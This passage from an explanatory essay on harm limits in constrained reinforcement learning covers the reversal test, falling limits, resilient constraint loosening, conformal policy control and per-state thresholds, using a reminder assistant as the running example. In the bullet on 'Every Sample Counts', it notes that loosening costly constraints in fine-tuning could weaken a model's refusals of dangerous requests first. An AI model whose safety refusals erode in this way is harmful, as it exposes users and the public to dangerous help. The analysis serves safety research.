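Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with the reliable supply preferred their own combination, as did 58% of the group with the unreliable one. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

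Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test while writing about whether to enhance human intelligence, but they intended their argument to apply to other reforms. The test is for people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too, they are claiming that the present value is better than anything near it on either side. Few values of any quantity have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the current one did, and they have the burden of explaining why it does.

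Suppose the assistant's developer opposes a limit of 1.0 interruptions because users would finish fewer tasks, and a limit of 3.0 because users would be annoyed. The developer then has to explain why 2.0 is the right balance, and the fact that the current version already operates at that level doesn't explain it. The test applies to people who treat the baseline's level of harm as correct. It is a weaker objection to the rule that harm must not rise, because someone can support that rule and also welcome reductions.

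One possible explanation is that years of adjustment have already found the best value. Bostrom and Ord consider the biological version of this argument, that evolution has already optimised human traits, and reply that conditions have changed since then and that evolution favours reproduction, not well-being. Similarly, if a company spent years tuning its assistant to keep users opening the app, 2.0 interruptions may well be the best value for that purpose, but that is little evidence of what is best for the users.

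Sometimes the present value is not the best, but switching would cost more than it gains. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system. To separate this defence from mere attachment to the status quo, they propose a double reversal test, which works like this for the assistant:

1. A phone update makes every notification louder, so the current policy would cause 3.0 unwanted interruptions instead of 2.0.
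2. The developer adds a filter that removes a third of them, which brings the number back to 2.0. Nearly everyone would approve.
3. A year later, another update makes notifications quiet again. With the filter still running, interruptions fall to 1.33.
4. Should the developer now remove the filter to get back to 2.0?

If the answer is no, then 1.33 interruptions a week with the filter are better than 2.0 without it, so the filter was probably worth adding before the phone update, when the assistant caused 2.0. Any disruption from installing it happens once, while the benefit continues. For example, if switching causes each user 5 extra interruptions while they get used to the new version, and then prevents 0.67 a week, it will have prevented more interruptions than it caused after about eight weeks.

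The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about courts. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that limited bakery employees to 10 hours of work a day and 60 hours a week, holding that the limit violated liberty of contract. Sunstein criticised the decision in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, a later response, he claimed that the Court of that era saw both the common law and the existing distribution of wealth as natural. On this account, the Court's mistake was to treat government inaction as the baseline for deciding what the constitution allowed. The response examines whether judges of that period thought this way, which is a separate question from whether such reasoning would be wrong.

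Applied to harm budgets, the argument is that the baseline's harm also results from someone's decision. The old assistant causes 2.0 interruptions because a developer once decided how often it should send reminders. If the developer now scores harm as the change from 2.0, a replacement that causes 1.9 counts as an improvement, and the remaining 1.9 interruptions do not count. Choosing 2.0 as the zero point favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement over the people it annoys. The developer therefore has to defend 2.0 like any other limit, though it may turn out to be acceptable.

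People may also have planned around the existing policy. A user may depend on the evening reminder to take medicine, and judges who have used the PSA for years have learned what a flag means. If the threshold moves from 4 to 6, the people flagged will be a much smaller and riskier group, and a judge who does not know this may be too lenient with them. This reliance is a good reason to announce a change and phase it in. It is a weaker reason to keep a harm indefinitely, especially when the people who rely on the policy are not the ones it harms.

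Uncertainty about untested changes is a better defence of the status quo, because the old policy's effects are at least known. Bostrom and Ord accept that leaving things alone can be prudent when the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large. But they object to treating uncertainty alone as a reason against change, since the results may also be better than expected. The choice should depend on whether the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. For the assistant, a bad experiment means a few annoying weeks, and the developer can reverse it. In the pretrial case, a mistake could mean a violent crime, or months in jail for someone who would have done nothing wrong.

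Uncertainty should become a weaker defence of the existing policy as evidence accumulates, but someone has to collect that evidence. If the policy is a fixed rule that never varies its decisions, the rule itself causes the uncertainty used to defend it.

### A ceiling is not a target

Supporters of relative limits can reply that the limit only has to prevent a disaster, because the reward can still favour policies that do less harm than the limit allows. Two of the studies support this. The pretrial method reduced flags by 95% because its objective penalised each one. In the sepsis study, the total penalty for rare treatments fell sharply under a no-worse rule when the objective included that penalty, but hardly at all when the objective counted only survival.

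The reply fails when causing harm earns the agent more reward. In the two-rule example, the agent chooses to be cautious only if its reward subtracts more than the value of 1.25 tasks for each interruption. If the reward subtracts less, the agent causes as many interruptions as the limit allows. The improvement therefore depends on setting this penalty correctly, which requires the kind of absolute judgement about harm that a relative limit seemed to avoid.

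It also fails when the reward ignores the people who are harmed. An assistant rewarded only for revenue from day workers' subscriptions gains no reward by letting night-shift workers sleep. Even a reward that favours less harm does not reduce harm if the method cannot show from the log that the better policy is safe, as happened with most of the PSA.

A developer can check for the first of these failures after training by looking at the multiplier. If it has settled above zero, the limit is holding harm at its present level, and lowering the limit would reduce both harm and reward. If the multiplier is zero and harm is well below the limit, optimizing for reward already keeps harm below the limit, and the baseline has little influence on the result.

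## When should a limit be relative, absolute or both?

A relative limit is easier to put into practice than an absolute limit but harder to justify to the people who bear the harm. The table compares the two, assuming the relative limit has a slack of zero or more.

| | Relative limit | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The baseline always meets it | Possibly no policy meets it |
| Measurement | Needs a fair comparison of two policies | Needs an accurate score on a meaningful scale |
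| Protection during learning | The agent can return to the baseline | Needs a known policy that is already within the limit |
| Pressure to improve | None once harm is at the baseline's level | Lasts until harm reaches the target |
| Legitimacy | Depends on whether today's harm is acceptable | Depends on who chose the number, and how |

A relative limit can cancel a scorer's bias, as explained earlier, but checking it takes more data. The difference between two averages is noisier than a single average, so a developer who collects new data on both policies needs about four times as many users in total for the same precision.

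How much a limit protects users during learning depends on how harmful the baseline is. Suppose the absolute limit is 1.0 interruptions per user per week. The current assistant causes 2.0, so each user-week on it exceeds the budget by 1.0. Returning to the baseline adds to the overrun, so the running-budget methods described earlier never allow an experiment. With a baseline of 0.3, the same limit leaves 0.7 to spare each user-week. If an experiment causes one user 3.0 interruptions in a week, three user-weeks on the baseline cover the excess. Under a relative limit with 10% slack, covering it would take 89 user-weeks.

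A limit of "no worse than today" is simple to explain, but it means the developer who built the old system effectively chose the limit. A fixed number can be as arbitrary as the limit of −4 in the threshold sweep described earlier, so it isn't automatically more legitimate. Surveys, expert panels and public deliberation can add legitimacy by giving other people a say.

A relative limit suits a one-time replacement of a system whose harm people already accept, especially if the harm score has an arbitrary zero or nobody knows what level of harm is achievable. An absolute limit suits cases where the harm is severe or irreversible, where the baseline is known to be too harmful, or where a long series of updates can make the baseline drift. At least one policy must be able to meet an absolute limit.

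The reminder assistant falls in between. Its baseline is too harmful according to the user study, but the developer may not yet have a replacement that meets the study's limit. The simplest combined rule is to apply whichever limit is stricter. This works well for a baseline of 0.3, where 10% slack gives a limit of 0.33. For a baseline of 2.0, the stricter limit is the absolute one, which the developer may still have no policy to meet.

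### A limit that falls over time

A developer can instead start at the baseline and tighten the limit in steps. The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. If $C$ is the original baseline's cost, $A$ the absolute target and $\rho$ the reduction per step, the limit at update $k$ is

$$d_k = \max\bigl\{\min(A, C),\; (1-\rho)^k\, C\bigr\}.$$

The second term starts at the baseline's cost and shrinks by a fraction $\rho$ each time. The first term stops the decline at the target, or at the baseline's cost if that is lower.

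| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2.0, A = 1.0, ρ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| C = 0.3, A = 1.0, ρ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second row shows why the rule needs the baseline as well as the target. Under the absolute limit alone, a developer could more than triple the harm of an assistant that now causes 0.3 interruptions.

The first step may not reduce the number of tasks users finish. In the two-rule example, users finish 11.25 tasks a week with the best mixture within a limit of 1.6, slightly more than the 11 they finish with the current assistant. The later steps do reduce the number, to 10.5 at the final limit of 1.0.

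A harmful baseline still allows a looser limit, but only temporarily. An assistant that starts at 4.0 interruptions reaches the limit of 1.0 after seven updates instead of four. The developer could also delay the limit's decline by releasing fewer updates, so $k$ should probably count months or quarters rather than updates. Like any limit based on the original baseline, the rule doesn't preserve early progress unless the developer also compares each update with the best version so far.

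### When no known policy meets the next step

Suppose again that the assistant must deliver certain appointment reminders, which by themselves cause 1.2 unwanted interruptions a week. It can meet the successive limits of 1.6 and 1.28, but not 1.02. With a standard Lagrangian algorithm, the multiplier then grows until finished tasks hardly count, and the assistant sends only the appointment reminders but still breaks the limit.

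Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) give an example of this in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. It could not meet both minimums. With fixed limits, it learned a policy that never monitored the third area, the only one that earned reward.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes the reverse case, where the constraint is a minimum level of task success. Until the agent reaches that level, the multiplier on the constraint grows, so training mostly improves success and does little to reduce cost. A developer who required a minimum number of finished tasks and then minimised interruptions would therefore get little protection from harm early in training.

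Developers can limit the damage by rescaling the multipliers so that they stay bounded. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this by imposing an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps and a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. Rescaling kept learning stable, which helps if a limit later becomes achievable but not if it stays out of reach.

A limit can also be achievable even if the log can't be used to prove that a new policy would meet it. In a remark on extending their method to fixed limits, Satija and colleagues describe the lowest limit that can be guaranteed from a log. In terms of harm, it is the baseline's harm, minus the estimated improvement, plus an allowance for error. If a log suggests that a new assistant would cause 0.7 fewer interruptions than the baseline's 2.0, and the error allowance is 0.2, the lowest limit is 1.5.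 The step to 1.6 therefore passes, but for the step to 1.28 the algorithm, as they describe it, would return "no solution found".

Returning "No solution found" is different from falling back on the baseline. The baseline is an acceptable answer under a relative limit because it meets that limit, but a baseline at 2.0 breaks the declining rule's limit of 1.6. If the software keeps the baseline without reporting the failure, the harm continues and nobody has to decide whether to accept it. The message makes the failure visible, so someone can decide whether to gather more data, run a gentler policy or openly loosen the limit.

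The message doesn't specify what should run in the meantime. Switching the system off is inconvenient if it is a reminder assistant but dangerous if it is an insulin pump. The developer should therefore decide in advance who acts on a failure, how soon, and which policy runs until then.

### Loosening a limit according to its price

Another response is to let the algorithm loosen the limit. *Resilient Control* (2020) proposes this for physical systems that suffer a shock. A resilient controller keeps operating when a conventional robust controller would report failure, and it violates its requirements in a controlled way.

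Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, turn the idea into a rule for machine learning. The designer states the desired limits and a function $h(u)$, which gives the penalty for loosening a limit by $u$. The algorithm loosens each limit until

$$h'(u) = \lambda^*(u),$$

where $\lambda^*(u)$ is the shadow price of the loosened limit. At this point, a little more loosening would add as much to the penalty as it would gain in performance. During training, the algorithm raises $u$ whenever the current multiplier is above $h'(u)$ and lowers it whenever the multiplier is below. The limits therefore adjust while the model learns.

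The rule allows more harm when an agent can gain more by causing it. Suppose the reminder assistant has a desired limit of 1.0, and raising the limit by $u$ carries a penalty of $h(u) = u^2$, measured in finished tasks. The limit rises until the marginal penalty, $2u$, equals the shadow price. At a shadow price of 1.25 tasks per interruption, $u$ is 0.625 and the limit becomes about 1.63. If better software gained 2.5 tasks per interruption, the limit would rise to 2.25, which is above the current assistant's 2.0.

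That can be reasonable if $h$ reflects how bad the harm is for the people who suffer it. The trade-off questions in the section on absolute limits also led to a higher limit when each interruption brought more finished tasks. But if the developer picks $h$ for convenience, the rule depends mostly on what the developer gains.

When there are several limits, the ones that require giving up the most finished tasks per interruption avoided loosen the most. Suppose avoiding one interruption to a night-shift worker means finishing 3 fewer tasks, and avoiding one to a day worker means finishing 1 fewer. With the same $h$ for both groups, the limit rises by 1.5 for night-shift workers and by 0.5 for day workers.

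An experiment by Hounie and colleagues shows this pattern. Several clients, each with its own images, trained a shared classifier without pooling their data. A constraint kept each client's error close to the average, to protect clients whose images differed most from the rest. The algorithm loosened this constraint most for clients with many images from rare classes. The paper's stated aim was to "sacrifice the performance of outliers" to benefit the majority. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy with and without loosening, then compared the accuracy at each rank. Depending on the setting, accuracy rose at 77% to 94% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, and the largest drop was between 9.1 and 23.3 points.

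In another experiment, the constraints required a classifier of handwritten digits to cope with rotated, shifted or resized images. The researchers had altered the images in most of the datasets in one of these ways, but the learning method was not given this information. Loosening the unsuitable constraints produced higher accuracy than keeping all the constraints fixed or using none. The rule works well here because each limit is a guess about what will improve the classifier, and nobody depends on it for protection.

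Ding and colleagues extend the rule to CMDPs and prove that their algorithms converge to the right combination of policy and limits. In the robot task, loosening the two minimums produced a policy that balanced all three areas. Two papers from 2026 use the same approach inside neural networks:

- *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) requires the error at each layer to be a set fraction below the error at the previous one, plus a slack that is proportional to the multiplier. This resembles the declining rule, except that each step starts from the previous layer's actual result.
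- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies separate constraints to individual training examples when fine-tuning language models, and with a quadratic penalty loosens the costliest ones most. If some of the examples taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusals that most reduced its performance on the main objective would be the first to weaken.

A developer can reduce this risk by combining the rule with a relative limit. If the loosened limit may not exceed the baseline's harm, the assistant's limit can move between 1.0 and 2.0 but cannot reach 2.25. The developer can also set a steeper penalty for loosening limits that protect vulnerable groups, or prohibit loosening some limits. In the example with two groups, if the penalty were three times as steep for night-shift workers, both limits would loosen by 0.5.

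### Enforcing a declared tolerance with a safe policy

Sometimes the developer already has a policy that meets the absolute limit and wants a more useful one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records from the safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The user declares a risk tolerance $\alpha$, which is the highest acceptable average loss. The method then restricts the new policy $\pi_t$ by capping its probabilities relative to the safe policy $\pi_0$:

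$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\bigl(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr).$$

With a very small $\beta$, this is the safe policy, and with a very large one it is the new policy. The calibration step chooses $\beta$:

1. Start with the smallest $\beta$.
2. Reweight the past records to represent the capped policy, using importance sampling as described earlier.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss, and include one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and a high weight.
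4. If the result is at most $\alpha$, increase $\beta$ and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last $\beta$ that passed.

The order of the search matters because, if the method picked the most aggressive policy that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk the data understated.

Suppose a safe assistant plays a sound with 10% of its reminders and sends the rest silently. In 1,000 records, users disliked 40 of the 100 reminders with sound and 45 of the 900 silent ones, or 8.5% overall. A new policy would use sound 70% of the time, which would raise the rate to 29.5%. With a tolerance of 15%, the calibration stops at $\beta \approx 1.16$, and the capped policy uses sound for about 28% of reminders. To follow the capped policy, the assistant draws proposals from the new policy. It accepts every silent reminder and about one in six with sound, and draws again after each rejection.

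The capped policy uses sound 2.8 times as often as the safe one, and no other action becomes more frequent by a larger factor. Like a quantilizer, the method therefore also limits harms that the loss function misses. In this example, those harms can rise to at most 2.8 times their level under the safe policy.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

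where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With $\alpha = 0.15$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.1585. The proof requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical version approximates them. The guarantee also covers only the average over situations and records, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same.

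This method can make an unsafe policy usable by restricting it, whereas the Seldonian tests described earlier only approve or reject a policy. The Seldonian guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds with high probability for the particular policy that passes.

The researchers tested policy control in three settings:

- *Choosing training data.* On three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without control.
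- *Designing sequences.* A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became unusable. Tolerances somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.
- *Searching for the best point on a surface.* With a 40% tolerance, violations stayed well below the limit, while a standard method exceeded it at all three settings tested.

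In a fourth experiment, a related method removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

Most of these losses are wasted trials rather than harm to people, and tolerances of 20% to 60% would be far too high for serious harm. Lower tolerances require much more data because of the imaginary worst-case record. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, even the safe policy would need 9,999 records with no harmful outcomes to pass.

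The main assumption is that the safe policy's risk is at most $\alpha$. Prinster and colleagues say that a user who knows little can set $\alpha$ loosely enough for any reasonable baseline to qualify. But choosing $\alpha$ to fit the baseline makes the limit relative again.

This assumption also restricts the method's use with the declining rule. As with SOOPER, the current assistant is too harmful to serve as the safe policy once the limit falls below 2.0. The same problem recurs each time the limit falls, unless the previous version did better than its own limit required. The method fits best once the limit has stopped falling at 1.0 and a deployed version meets it. Before then, the developer needs a less harmful policy and enough records of its use.

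### A limit for each situation

A single budget for the whole process, whether relative or absolute, can hide where the harm falls. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead set a threshold $\theta(s)$ for each state. After every history $h$ that the agent might encounter, the expected cost from then on must satisfy

$$V_c^{\pi}(h) \le \theta(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state and later costs count for less.

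Their three-state example can be applied to reminders. Half of the users have asked for no interruptions, and the other half accept one. Both groups later reach the same situation, in which a reminder would finish one task and cause one interruption. Under an overall budget of 0.5 interruptions per user, the assistant could remind only those who accept an interruption, only those who refused, or a random half of everyone. Each option finishes 0.5 tasks per user and uses the whole budget, so the overall budget gives no reason to prefer one. Separate thresholds of 0 interruptions for users who refused and 1 for users who accept allow only the first option.

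State-by-state thresholds also prevent an agent from saving up its harm budget and using it all at once. With a budget of 8 interruptions a month, an assistant could stay silent for three weeks and then interrupt someone 8 times in the fourth. A threshold on expected harm from the fourth week onwards can rule this out.

But these thresholds don't count harm that has already happened. A user who has just had 8 interruptions gets the same future allowance as one who has had none, so the developer may also need an overall budget.

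Under the stricter requirement, the best policy may have to depend on earlier states, whereas in an ordinary CMDP it can depend on the current state alone. In the example, a policy without memory treats both groups the same once they reach the shared situation, so it can't send anyone a reminder. The best policy also depends on which group the user came from. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

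Policies with memory are easier to find. For each state, the algorithm starts with a large set of possible pairs of future reward and future cost. It repeatedly removes pairs whose cost exceeds the state's threshold and pairs that no action can lead to, until the sets stop changing. The agent keeps one pair as a target and updates it after each step, so it doesn't have to store its whole history. The resulting policy is close to optimal and exceeds each threshold by at most a small amount that the user chooses. If no pair is left for the starting state, the algorithm stops and reports that no policy can meet the thresholds exactly.

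The thresholds can be relative, absolute or a mixture. If each state's threshold equals the harm the baseline would go on to cause from there, the baseline meets all of them. The developer can then set lower, absolute thresholds only where harm is most serious, for example when the user is driving. The developer then doesn't have to find an absolute number for every situation, but the lower thresholds may be impossible to meet.

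So far the method works only for small problems. It needs a known model of the environment, and the published demonstration has 4 states and 5 actions. Each additional type of harm adds a dimension to the sets, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of types.
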